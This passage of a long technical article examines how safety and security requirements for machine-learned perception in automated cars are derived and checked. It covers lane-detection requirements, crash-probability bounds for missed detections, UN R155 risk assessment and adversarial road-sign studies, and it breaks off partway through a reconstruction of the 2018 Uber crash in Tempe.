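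Shahbeigi and colleagues also recognise that developers can't use probabilities to excuse a systematic failure, such as a gap in the training data that makes the network fail every time. Developers must remove these failures, and must repeat the safety process if they find any reproducible failure in validation. Taken literally, that rule would reject almost any network, because a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same image and so repeats its mistakes.

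The justifications are still useful because they let a reader find the exact step where a number is no longer supported. The authors left the full derivations to a longer paper. No such paper appears in a July 2026 copy of the University of York's *Research papers* list or on co-author Victoria Hodge's news page, which has entries up to 12 October (University of York, 2026).

### The same requirements in every partial domain

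Under AMLAS, developers write performance and robustness requirements separately. In the case study, they instead write the performance requirements once and attach them to a list of partial operational domains (PODs), each a subset of the ODD. They might begin with a sunny domain, then add one that differs only in having rain. They keep adding domains until the list covers everything in the ODD that affects the network, and they record any attributes they leave out as irrelevant.

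A network that meets its recall and precision limits in every partial domain also meets them in any mixture of those domains, because overall recall and precision are weighted averages of the values in each domain. Checking each domain separately also reveals poor performance in rain, even when the test set contains little rain. A similar check on each human figure in SMIRK's verification data would have revealed the problem with the construction worker.

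The difficulty is choosing the domains. The paper merges them into a tree of attributes, which can list rain under weather and darkness under lighting without showing whether any domain contained rain at night. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic method for degraded camera images. It uses situation coverage, a measure of how many of the possible combinations of conditions a set of tests or requirements includes.

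They adapted an earlier list of 30 causes of degradation and kept 22, including scratched lenses, ageing electronics and distortion by the windscreen. Each cause has two or three states. A scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection. The method then lists the combinations within each of five groups:

| Group | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing variation | 72 |
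| Change over time | 36 |
| Usage | 108 |
| Environment | 12 |
| Interaction with other systems | 24 |

Each combination becomes a partial domain with the same performance requirement. In the paper's example, a pedestrian detector must find people at a crossing from 50 metres away "under all conditions" in the chosen domain.

The five grids have 252 rows in total, but no row combines a scratched lens with low light, because these conditions belong to different groups. Combining all the groups would give about 81 million rows. To show with 95% confidence that precision exceeds 0.995 in one row, a developer needs about 600 independent detections, none of them false. Covering every row would therefore take about 150,000 detections for the separate grids and 48 billion for the combined one.

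Excluding impossible combinations helps little, because it shrinks only the usage grid, from 144 rows to 108. Ruling out vehicle impacts that do not displace the camera gives that number. The paper also lists scratches as occurring together with obstructions, and changed vehicle dynamics together with a displaced camera. Applying those rules strictly would leave 70 rows, but the published grid includes a scratch without an obstruction.

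Shahbeigi and colleagues present this as a position paper. It uses illustrative rather than actual expert judgements and reports no tests. The coverage paper includes extreme temperature because it can affect the camera, while the lane study suggests that developers may be able to ignore ambient temperature. The coverage method leaves out faults that only drop frames, since these do not alter the images. Dropped frames matter for lane centring because they force the tracker to extrapolate, so another part of the safety case would have to cover them.

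The authors plan to look for ways to prioritise the most critical domains. In April 2026 the University of York announced a method that does this for drones in underground mines. The method uses fuzzy logic, which replaces sharp boundaries between risk levels with gradual ones, and it reclassifies many situations from high to medium risk. Nobody has yet applied it to the lane detector.

### What a test would need

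The York team did not train or test any network against the lane-centring requirements. Such a test would need continuous video at the intended frame rate, with the true position of every marking in metres and enough frames from each partial domain. It would also need a rule for how accurate a detection must be to count as correct. The developers would then have to connect the network to the tracker and controller to see whether an accuracy of 0.889 is enough to keep the car in its lane.

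Public data would not be enough, because the usual lane-detection benchmarks lack accurate maps and leave out the vehicle's speed and dimensions, as Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2024) found in *LSM*. They therefore used a driving simulator to test two existing networks, UFLD and LaneATT, on motorways, country roads and town streets. They gave each frame a safety score from 0 to 1, based on how far ahead the network detected both markings, how far the detected lane centre was from the true one, and how severe a resulting collision could be.

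On one stretch of motorway, LaneATT had a precision of 0.69 but a safety score of 0.97, because most of its errors were too small to take the car out of its lane. On one country road, its recall was 0.77 but its safety score was only 0.13. Neither network's precision exceeded 0.79 in any scenario, far below York's 0.995. But Gamerdinger and colleagues counted any point more than 10 cm from the true marking as false, so the same networks might score much better under a rule closer to York's 0.66 m. They also calculated the safety score from the detections alone, without simulating a car that followed those detections.

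One of their constructed examples concerns detection range, which York's model requirements do not mention. A car travelling at 100 km/h detects the right-hand marking for 60 metres ahead but the left-hand one for only 30. Precision is about 100% and recall about 75%, yet if the lane ended just beyond those 30 metres, the car would still reach that point at 65 km/h, even under emergency braking. A network could reach York's recall of 0.910 on markings close to the car and still not detect them far enough ahead for the car's speed.

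## A stopped car ahead, from missed detections to crash probability

Four years before the York study, researchers at the University of Waterloo and the Japanese car-parts maker Denso linked a real detector's measured error rate to the probability of a crash. They wanted to close a gap in published safety arguments (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021, *The missing link*). One template had a sample claim at the top that a car would average at most 89 crashes per million miles, and another at the bottom that its detector recognised traffic lights in 87% of images, but it didn't show how the detection rate affected the crash rate.

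### Hazardous misperception patterns

A misperception is a frame in which a component's output differs from the truth. Most misperceptions do no harm, either because the object is far from the car's path or because the error lasts only a moment. Salay and colleagues therefore define a hazardous misperception pattern, which has two parts:

- **A scenario** in which some mistake by the car would cause a crash. For example, the car is waiting to turn left and another car is approaching.
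- **The sequences of misperceptions** that would cause that mistake, such as enough frames in which the detector misses the oncoming car or puts it too far away.

The probability that a crash of this kind happens at any given frame is then a product of three factors:

P(crash) = P(crash | scenario and pattern) × P(pattern | scenario) × P(scenario)

The first factor is the crash rate, the share of such sequences that end in a collision. Developers can estimate it by injecting the errors into a simulation. The second is how often the detector produces the pattern in that scenario, and the third is how often the car encounters the scenario. Retraining the network normally changes only the second factor, so developers can keep the rest of the argument.

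The total is the sum of the products for all patterns, which must not overlap. Developers also need to add a remainder for crashes that no pattern covers. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on an American catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles. But those crashes involved human drivers, and a driverless car may crash in other ways.

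Developers can use the equation to turn a maximum crash probability into requirements for the detector, by dividing that probability among the patterns and calculating how often the detector may produce each one. They can also measure the detector's errors and use the equation to calculate an upper limit on the crash probability. This second calculation shows which pattern contributes most, and so where to improve the detector first.

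BMW's framework uses similar factors to derive requirements from a risk budget and to estimate the risk of a design. In an example from Werling and colleagues, with numbers chosen for clarity rather than realism, a car has stopped between two lanes and partly blocks the road. The automated car meets this situation once in 50 hours, always crashes if it does not react, and causes a serious injury in one crash out of ten. A budget of 10⁻⁹ such injuries per hour therefore allows it to fail to react in 5 × 10⁻⁷ of these encounters, or one in two million. Werling and colleagues also simulated a proposed design and found a risk about ten times the total budget, so the design had to change.

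### Fourteen missed frames

The Waterloo example concerns a car that approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h. Its detector, PointPillars, finds road users in laser scans, at ten scans (frames) per second. The test data come from KITTI, a public collection recorded around the German city of Karlsruhe in clear summer daylight. Salay and colleagues worked out how many missed frames it takes to cause a crash:

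1. The car brakes gently, at 2.01 m/s², to stop four metres short. From 40 km/h it has to begin 34.7 metres away and takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames.
2. If the system loses sight of the stopped car, it stops braking and may accelerate. When it sees the car again, it can brake at no more than 2.86 m/s². The shortest interruption that causes a crash is 0.48 seconds, or five frames, starting 19.65 metres from the stopped car.
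3. The car's tracker drops an object only after nine missed frames in a row. A crash therefore takes at least 9 + 5 = 14 missed frames.

The standard braking formulas give nearly the same interruption, 0.48 seconds. With 19.65 metres left, the car has slowed to 7.9 m/s. After accelerating for 0.48 seconds, it reaches 9.4 m/s and needs 15.4 of the remaining 15.5 metres to stop.

The result depends heavily on the brakes and the tracker. An emergency braking rate of 2.86 m/s² is very weak. With the 7.6 m/s² of the simpler driver model in UN Regulation 157, it would take 19 missed frames to cause a crash, and the final crash bound would be several hundred times lower. The count of 14 missed frames also depends on the car braking again as soon as the detector finds the stopped car. If the tracker needed three more frames to accept it, 11 misses would be enough and the bound would be about 24 times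 higher. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) found such delays in simulation, where the controller treated a reappearing car as newly detected and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

### From miss rates to one crash in 125 hours

Salay and colleagues expected the detector to miss more in crowded scenes, which they defined as those with more than ten objects within 40 metres. They therefore tested crowded and normal scenes separately, using frames with a car directly ahead. To each measured miss rate m they added a margin for sampling error at 99% confidence, where N is the number of frames:

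margin = 2.58 × √(m(1 − m) / N)

They then assumed that the detector misses each frame independently with probability p, the raised miss rate. The probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is the binomial sum

P(14 or more) = Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames from 55.

| | Normal scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
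| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution per approach | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to about 10⁻⁴, or one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. For exposure, the paper assumes a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. The car travels 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 ends an approach, a probability of 0.0022. Salay and colleagues set the crash rate to 1, and multiplying the three values gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame.

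The paper does not convert this figure to an hourly rate, which is easier to judge. At ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, the rate is about 0.008 crashes per hour, or roughly one every 125 hours. Someone who drove an hour a day would have about three such crashes a year.

About 89% of the bound comes from crowded scenes, although the detector missed the car ahead in a slightly smaller share of frames there than elsewhere. It missed the car in three of the 67 crowded frames, and the bound includes a large margin because the sample is so small. Pooling all 1,546 frames would make the bound about ten times lower. The high figure for crowded scenes therefore reflects a lack of data more than a known weakness, and the developers should first collect more crowded frames.

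More detailed categories make this problem worse. *CUBICS* (2026), which also estimates miss rates separately for each situation, warns that with dozens of conditions, many combinations will have little evidence. The results then depend mainly on the assumptions made before testing.

The margin for crowded scenes is also too small. Its formula uses a normal approximation to the binomial distribution, which is adequate above 30 frames according to the paper, but three misses are too few for the approximation to be accurate. An exact 99% interval has an upper limit of 15.4% instead of 11.0%. The binomial sum rises steeply with this limit, so the whole bound becomes about 16 times higher, or one crash in eight hours.

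### Why the figure is not a prediction

Apart from that margin, most of the choices in the calculation overstate the risk. It assumes that every approach starts at top speed and that every intersection has a stopped car. Removing only the margins, by using the measured miss rates instead of the raised ones, lowers the result by a factor of about 170, to 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ per frame, or one crash in more than 21,000 hours.

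The largest overstatement comes from counting any 14 misses, including scattered ones that the tracker would bridge. The system loses the stopped car only if the detector misses nine frames in a row. If misses are independent, that happens in about one approach in 190 million, even at the raised miss rates.

Setting the crash rate to 1 makes less difference. In the 2025 simulations of safety controllers, losing detection of the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. If the same rate applied to the stopped car, the bound would fall by a factor of less than four.

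The figure also covers only one kind of crash. It leaves out errors in the stopped car's estimated position or speed, false detections, and every other scenario, and the paper gives no value for these. It assumes that the rest of the car works as designed. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* likewise assumes a working, correctly calibrated camera. The figure is therefore an upper bound on the probability of one kind of crash, in conditions like those in the data, provided that misses are independent.

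### When one miss makes the next more likely

Salay and colleagues concede that misses are not independent from frame to frame when the car is unusual. If the detector misses such a car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. Elsewhere they treat errors due to rain as independent between frames, but errors due to a car's reflective surface as persisting for as long as that car is in view. They propose a separate formula for unusual cars but do not supply one.

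The missing formula could greatly change the answer, because two different detectors could both have a 5.2% miss rate. One misses each car in a random 5.2% of frames, and produces 14 misses in about one approach in 1.7 million. The other misses 5.2% of cars in every frame and always detects the rest. It would hit a stopped car in one approach out of 19, or about four times an hour. As with the pedestrian detector, a test on separate frames cannot distinguish the two.

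The same weakness affects requirements derived downward. Suppose this kind of crash is allowed 10⁻⁸ times per hour, the limit that York set for leaving the lane. Under the binomial formula, the detector could then miss the car ahead in 2.6% of frames. Cutting the miss rate from 6.7% to 2.6% looks achievable, and according to the formula it would make the car hundreds of thousands of times safer than the published bound. But if the detector consistently missed even one stopped car in eight billion, those misses alone would bring the crash rate to the limit.

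Newer detectors can miss cars for long periods. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, examined three detection systems on two large public collections of driving data. In a recording from one collection, BEVFusion, which combines laser scans with camera images, failed to match a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, or some 160 frames. It missed 44% of cars overall in that collection. If misses at that rate were independent, the probability of 160 in a row would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. In the other collection, BEVFusion missed a car directly ahead for 38 labelled frames, or about 19 seconds.

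Kaul and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show how common long runs of misses are. Some misses may also be position errors, because detections more than two metres from an object's true centre did not count. Even so, the 16-second run is far longer than the 14 frames in the Waterloo example and is incompatible with independent misses.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied the stopped-car argument to a YOLOv5 camera detector. They used images from BDD100K, an American dataset with varied weather and lighting. Even after they excluded two sets of conditions in which the detector was unreliable, their bound on the miss rate was 23%. They multiplied this bound by the exposure, without a binomial sum, and obtained 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour.

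Counting every missed car as a crash gives a lower crash probability than the original method would, although Salvi and colleagues call this shortcut conservative. An approach contains 55 frames, and with a 23% miss rate the binomial formula gives a 40% chance of at least 14 misses. Salvi and colleagues also built a monitor to warn of unreliable detections, but it caught none of the hazardous misses in their validation images. A neural network they tried for comparison caught most of them, but raised false alarms on 77% of the images.

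*TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor that reads the internal activity of a laser-scan detector over a sequence of frames, and tests whether this reveals missed objects better than reading one frame at a time. Without such a monitor, the planning software receives no sign that the detector has missed anything.

Another way to avoid the assumption is to count whole encounters. Werling and colleagues have test drivers repeat a scenario on a track and record how far away each sensor first detects the obstacle reliably. A run of missed frames then counts as one late detection, whatever caused the misses. To support the Waterloo figure of one failure in 10,000 approaches, testers would need about 30,000 approaches without a failure. With a stopped car every 500 metres, that is 15,000 km of driving, which a small test fleet could manage.

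BMW's limit of one failure in two million encounters is too strict to test this way, so the design relies on agreement between at least two of three sensors. This again raises the question of independence, this time whether the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues note that radar and laser scanners can both miss a stationary object, because their software has trouble separating it from the background. The two are therefore likely to fail together when the object is a stopped car. Rain adds another dependence, because it shortens the detection distance and lengthens the braking distance at the same time.

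Some faults affect all the sensors at once. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it is reasonable to assume that sensors fail independently in cases such as when sunlight blinds the camera and the radar still works. That assumption can be wrong when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them. It can also be wrong when a calibration error shifts one sensor's measurements relative to another's, because each sensor still appears healthy.

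### Counting only hazardous errors

The miss rates in the Waterloo example are what Salay and colleagues call risk-aware performance metrics. Such a metric is the share of frames, within one scenario and one set of conditions, that contain an error belonging to a hazardous pattern. (The formula in the paper counts the frames without such an error, but the results use the frames with one.)

Suppose a scan shows 11 cars, one of them directly ahead. A detector that misses only the car ahead has a recall of 91%, while one that finds only that car has a recall of 9%. Recall and mean average precision would both favour the first detector, even though it makes the hazardous error, because they treat a miss beside the road like a miss in the vehicle's path. Unlike these general accuracy scores, a risk-aware metric can be traced to a hazard.

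The Waterloo metric is still fairly crude, since it counts a missed car ahead at any distance and whether or not it has stopped. Kaul and colleagues instead calculate how hard the car would have to brake for an object it missed. For a stationary object at distance R, a car travelling at speed v with a reaction time of t needs a deceleration of

a = v² / (2(R − vt))

Kaul and colleagues score a missed object by the highest deceleration the car would need to stop in time while the detector misses it. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the Waterloo car at 40 km/h must brake at 2.0 m/s² when the stopped car is 34.7 metres away. If it is still at full speed 20 metres away, it must brake at 3.7 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver. For false detections, they add up the speed the car would lose by braking unnecessarily, so a false object that persists scores worse than one that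 flickers.

By these measures, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds for a critical error. The measures can also reverse a comparison based on error counts. On one collection, the detector CenterPoint reported about 40,000 false cars and another system, AB3DMOT, reported about 36,000, but AB3DMOT's false cars lasted longer and would have caused 50% more unnecessary braking. BEVFusion had far fewer false cars than either, but the most critical misses. All three used the same confidence threshold, which does not mean the same thing for each detector, so a different setting could change the ranking.

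Deciding which errors are hazardous is difficult. Kaul and colleagues first check whether the self-driving car and the object could collide within five seconds, but this check ignores lanes and road edges. On the same collection, about 90% of the missed cars they rated critical were outside the self-driving car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. A stricter check, which follows one predicted path for each vehicle, kept 2% of missed objects instead of 98%. However, it can overlook a collision if either vehicle changes course. They therefore recommend using the scores to find cases to investigate, not to certify that a car is safe.

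Other researchers have compared their scores with simulated crashes. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a metric that checks whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the car, because a box that is too short can make the object seem farther away than it is. The paper compares this metric with the collision rate in simulations where the car drives using the detector's output. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) scores object and lane detection together, since an error in one can make an error in the other more dangerous. On a collection of simulated accidents, its score identified critical errors that precision and recall missed.

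## Security requirements and tampered road signs

The calculations for the stopped car treat missed detections as chance events, but an attacker can search for the input that a detector handles worst and put it beside the road. Suppose sign-recognition software copes with 999 out of 1,000 possible alterations to a stop sign. It misses one altered sign in 1,000 if alterations occur at random, but every altered sign if an attacker finds the alteration that works and uses only that one. An average miss rate is therefore a poor measure of security, and developers need to limit a different quantity.

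### UN Regulation 155

The general requirement comes from UN Regulation 155. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the car-security company VicOne. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires a manufacturer to run a certified cybersecurity management system, carry out an "exhaustive risk assessment" of each vehicle type, and protect the vehicle against the risks it identifies. As with the safety case under Regulation 185, manufacturers derive the specific requirements themselves. The approval authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protective measures, concentrating on risks that the assessment rates as high. If a manufacturer underrates a risk, the authority is therefore less likely to test the protection against it.

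An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, with matching countermeasures. One threat is manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The annex gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and the countermeasure is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. This does not address altered road signs, because someone can alter a sign without access to the car. The annex also suggests comparing data from different sources, which would help with signs, but it lists this under tampering with records such as mileage. It does not mention road signs or learned components.

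According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2022), manufacturers must still consider "any other relevant risk", and regulators at a 2022 workshop concluded that the annex should not become a checklist. The EU's risk assessment, NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), ranks deceptive inputs among the top 14 of 107 risks and interprets the annex as covering false sensor inputs. It also reports that nobody has yet recorded an attack outside research aimed directly at a car's onboard AI, and that such an attack would be hard to prove. Developers therefore have no attack statistics to start from, whereas for safety they have crash statistics.

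### From asset to requirement

Manufacturers widely use the ISO/SAE 21434 standard for the risk assessment. The table applies the standard's steps, as *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises them, to an altered stop sign, then adds the resulting requirement. The ratings are illustrative.

| Step | What the developers decide | Altered stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protection | The sign reader's output, which must be correct |
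| Damage scenario | What harm could follow | The car crosses a junction without stopping |
| Threat scenario | How an attack could cause the harm | Someone alters a stop sign so that the reader misses it but people can still read it |
| Impact | Negligible to severe, for safety, finances, operation and privacy | Severe for safety |
| Attack feasibility | Very low to high, for each way of carrying out the attack | Medium |
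| Risk value | 1 to 5, from impact and feasibility | 4 |
| Treatment | Avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk | Reduce |
| Cybersecurity goal | What the vehicle must achieve | An altered sign does not make the car miss a stop |
| Derived requirement | What a component must do | A limit on missed signs that holds for every alteration in a defined set |

*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that developers derive the safety impact from ISO 26262. That safety standard also covers how often a dangerous situation arises, but in the security analysis developers instead rate how feasible the attack is, usually by adding up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need.

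An attack may take several steps, and there may be several ways to carry it out. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) rates each path by its hardest step and the whole threat by its easiest path:

effort for the threat = minimum over paths of (maximum over steps of the effort)

In a safety analysis, removing nine of ten equally frequent causes lowers the risk by 90%. But if a security analysis rates risk by the easiest of ten attack paths, blocking the other nine doesn't change the rating.

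The feasibility rating also depends on the method. Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting (2025), who assess companies against the standard, point out that the standard recommends ways to rate impact and feasibility but does not specify exactly how to do so. A simpler method bases the rating only on whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby, through local access or physically. Physical attacks normally get the lowest rating, since the attacker has to go to each car. But one altered sign affects every car that passes it. If a team nevertheless classified altering the sign as a physical attack, the risk value could fall from 4 to 2, and the team might decide to retain the risk. It would then have to record its reasons, but it would derive no requirement for the sign reader.

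### One picture, two standards

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* analyses both the safety and the security of one camera-based network. It examines five weaknesses: poor generalisation, inefficiency, lack of explainability, implausible outputs and lack of robustness. According to the paper, ISO 26262 covers none of them and ISO/SAE 21434 covers only robustness, while the American standard UL 4600 covers all five.

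The safety and security analyses overlap most on robustness, because attackers can exploit the same sensitivity that makes a network fail by accident. The safety goal is to ensure that perception is robust against adversarial manipulation, and the security goal is to avoid perception errors caused by such manipulation. These goals are nearly the same, and neither includes a number that a developer could test against.

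The paper treats implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in the air, as more important for security than for safety, because an attacker could provoke them deliberately. It rates a sticker that hides another vehicle as a high risk, with medium feasibility because the attacker has to be nearby. All these ratings are the authors' own judgement, made without incident data or a panel of experts, so they are weak evidence of how large the risks are.

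ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 can also leave a gap in how they cover tampered signs. ISO 21448 covers graffiti on a stop sign, but not the same marks painted to mislead cars, because it excludes attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 applies to a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, according to iTeh Standards' *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*. A road sign is not one of these, so the security team has to treat it as a way to attack the sign reader. The camera image may be identical in both cases, so developers could use the same test images for the safety and security analyses, but each analysis would need its own pass criteria.

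### Limiting the worst case

A requirement on the sign reader might be worded as follows, with invented numbers: "For every alteration that covers at most a tenth of a stop sign and leaves it readable to people, the reader misses the sign in no more than 1% of approaches." In symbols, if A is the set of such alterations,

max over a in A of P(miss | a) ≤ 0.01

The probability covers what the attacker does not control, such as the light and the car's speed. A requirement for natural disturbances such as haze can use an average over conditions instead of the maximum. Developers could define "readable to people" using experiments on human tolerance like those of Hu and colleagues.

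The set A of alterations has to come from the threat scenario, and it is the weakest part of the derivation. An attacker can choose an alteration just outside A, such as one that covers an eighth of the sign. But if developers make A too large, it will include alterations that make signs unreadable even to people.

This requirement is also harder to verify than a failure rate. About 300 independent approaches without a miss support the 1% limit for one alteration but not for the next, because an attacker does not choose at random from the alterations already tested. If a single alteration pushes the miss rate above 1%, the reader fails the requirement. To show that it passes, developers would have to test every alteration in the set or prove the limit mathematically for all of them. Otherwise, they can show only that they found no such alteration, and the strength of that evidence depends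 on how well they searched. Regulation 155 requires "appropriate and sufficient testing" but does not specify how thorough the search must be.

### Thirty combinations, two successes

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether altered signs that fool laboratory networks also fool cars on the market. They presented the study at NDSS 2025, a security conference. They borrowed or rented four of the five models they list, all from model years 2023 or 2024: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They do not reveal which four, to protect the manufacturers.

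One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five pairings of car and sign. The team tested three published attacks that hide signs, each in two versions, on every pairing, for a total of 30 combinations. They drove each combination three times on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or on passing a speed limit sign.

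| Attack | Success on unfamiliar laboratory networks, from the original papers | Successful combinations on cars |
|---|---|---|
| A | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| B | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| C | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The laboratory results poorly predicted how the attacks would affect the cars. The attack with the best laboratory score had no effect on any car. The two successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, and each worked in all three runs. Other cars of that model presumably use the same software, so one altered sign could affect all of them. For a worst-case requirement, that risk matters more than the low average success rate.

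The team had to recreate the attacks because the original code was not public. Their versions did about as well as the originals or better in a laboratory check, so poor copies probably do not explain the failures. However, with only three runs, an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three in about one case out of 16. Wang and colleagues reply that each run gave the car many chances to detect the sign, and that they never saw mixed results.

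They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure assumes that each brand uses one system, and it includes the sales of all five brands although they tested only four. If the untested car was the Toyota, the share falls to about 19%. The tests cover systems that display signs to a driver, not driverless cars.

### Signs the car remembers

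The researchers suspected that memory protected the cars. To test this, they displayed an unaltered sign in front of a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds of losing sight of it, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

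With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed in every period long enough for the car to store it. To plant a false sign, one success is enough. If there are m such periods and the attack works in each with probability x, then

P(sign stays hidden) = xᵐ and P(false sign is stored) = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

With x = 0.5 and five periods, the probabilities are 3% and 97%. A network-level score would rate both attacks at 50%.

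Wang and colleagues applied a version of this formula to measurements at different distances. The three hiding attacks worked in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames against the networks they were designed for. These success rates fell to 7%, 45% and 5% when the calculation accounted for memory. Another method can both hide and fake signs, and its estimated success rate on networks it was not designed for was 12% for hiding and 64% for faking. The team did not test false signs on the cars, so the evidence that memory makes faking easier comes only from the calculation.

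Memory does not explain the results on the cars well either. The only car without memory resisted every attack, and two attacks defeated one of the cars that had it. Four cars are too few to refute the explanation, but something else must also have made a difference.

The formula also treats the periods as independent, but the same altered sign stays in view throughout, so one failure probably makes the next more likely, as with missed cars. At the test speed of 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, and the two successful attacks hid the sign for that whole time in every run. At 30 mph, the approach takes less than four seconds. A car that remembers the signs it detects would have fewer chances to detect this one at the higher speed, so the slow tests may overstate how hard it is to hide a sign on the road.

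Developers can make false signs harder to plant by having the car store a sign only after detecting it in at least two of five periods. If the car has an independent 50% chance of detecting a sign in each period, this rule lowers the probability of storing a false sign from 97% to 81%, but raises the probability of missing a real sign that an attacker has tried to hide from 3% to 19%. If the attack instead changes one sign into another, the result depends on whether the car keeps its first reading or its latest. Wang and colleagues left that case for later.

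### The network or the whole car

Researchers disagree about whether the robustness requirement should apply to the perception models or the whole system. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* states its safety goal for the perception models and recommends adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images), although it also mentions combining sensors. Wang and colleagues judge an attack by its effect on the whole system. They still see value in network-level scores, but calculate that these can differ from the effect on the car by nearly 50 percentage points.

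Harm depends on what the whole car does, which is a reason to set the requirement on the whole system. A map can show a hidden stop sign if the sign is permanent, and a memory of earlier detections can compensate when the network misses a sign many times in a row. A requirement on the network alone doesn't account for either, so developers might spend effort on failures that the rest of the car already handles.

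A car's other sensors may offer little help against a tampered sign. Of the 13 brands that Wang and colleagues found to offer sign recognition, 12 mention only a camera in their manuals or on their websites. Ordinary radar cannot read what is printed on a sign, and other sensors have their own weaknesses. The NIS Cooperation Group cites a 2025 demonstration in which researchers deceived a car's laser scanner from 110 metres away while the car was travelling at 60 km/h.

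Adding sensors also protects less against an attacker than against random errors, because an attacker can try to deceive all of them. If the hardest step determines the effort of an attack, a second sensor that is as easy to deceive as the first does not change the feasibility rating. To change it, the additional source has to be harder to manipulate than the sign, as a well-protected map might be.

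The stronger case is for setting the requirement on the whole car and deriving the network's share from it, because a developer who knows only the network cannot tell which failure limit is right. Suppose the car may fail to store an altered sign in at most 1% of approaches and has five chances per approach. If the chances are independent, the network may fail in up to 40% of them, because 0.4⁵ is about 0.01. If they all fail together, the limit is 1%. For false signs with the same 1% limit per approach, the network's limit is much stricter if the chances are independent, at about 0.2% per chance.

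This could become a practical problem under Regulation 155. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK presented a concept in April 2026 for approving electronic components separately from the vehicle. Japan asked whether the whole vehicle would still need a risk assessment after someone installs an approved component. It would if the component reads signs, because a network that is adequate in a car that remembers signs and has a map could be inadequate in a car with neither.

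## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe and the missing requirement for jaywalkers

A developer can set a component's limits wrongly, as with a sign reader approved for the wrong car, or leave out a requirement altogether. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian recorded as killed in a collision with a self-driving car. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 metres) away, and Uber's software did not account for people who cross elsewhere.

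The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated the crash and reconstructed it from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system (ADS), which was driving at about 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit. The vehicle operator, an employee in the driver's seat, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

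### The last six seconds

The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". Most classes had a goal, which was an assumption about where the object was heading. The goal of a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally to continue along that lane. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its earlier positions (its tracking history). Whenever the object's class changed, the software discarded that history.

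| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | What else happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | The laser scanner detects her, as a new object without a history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | The class changes and the history is lost |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | The class holds, so the software uses the short new history |
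| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane | Each switch erases the history |
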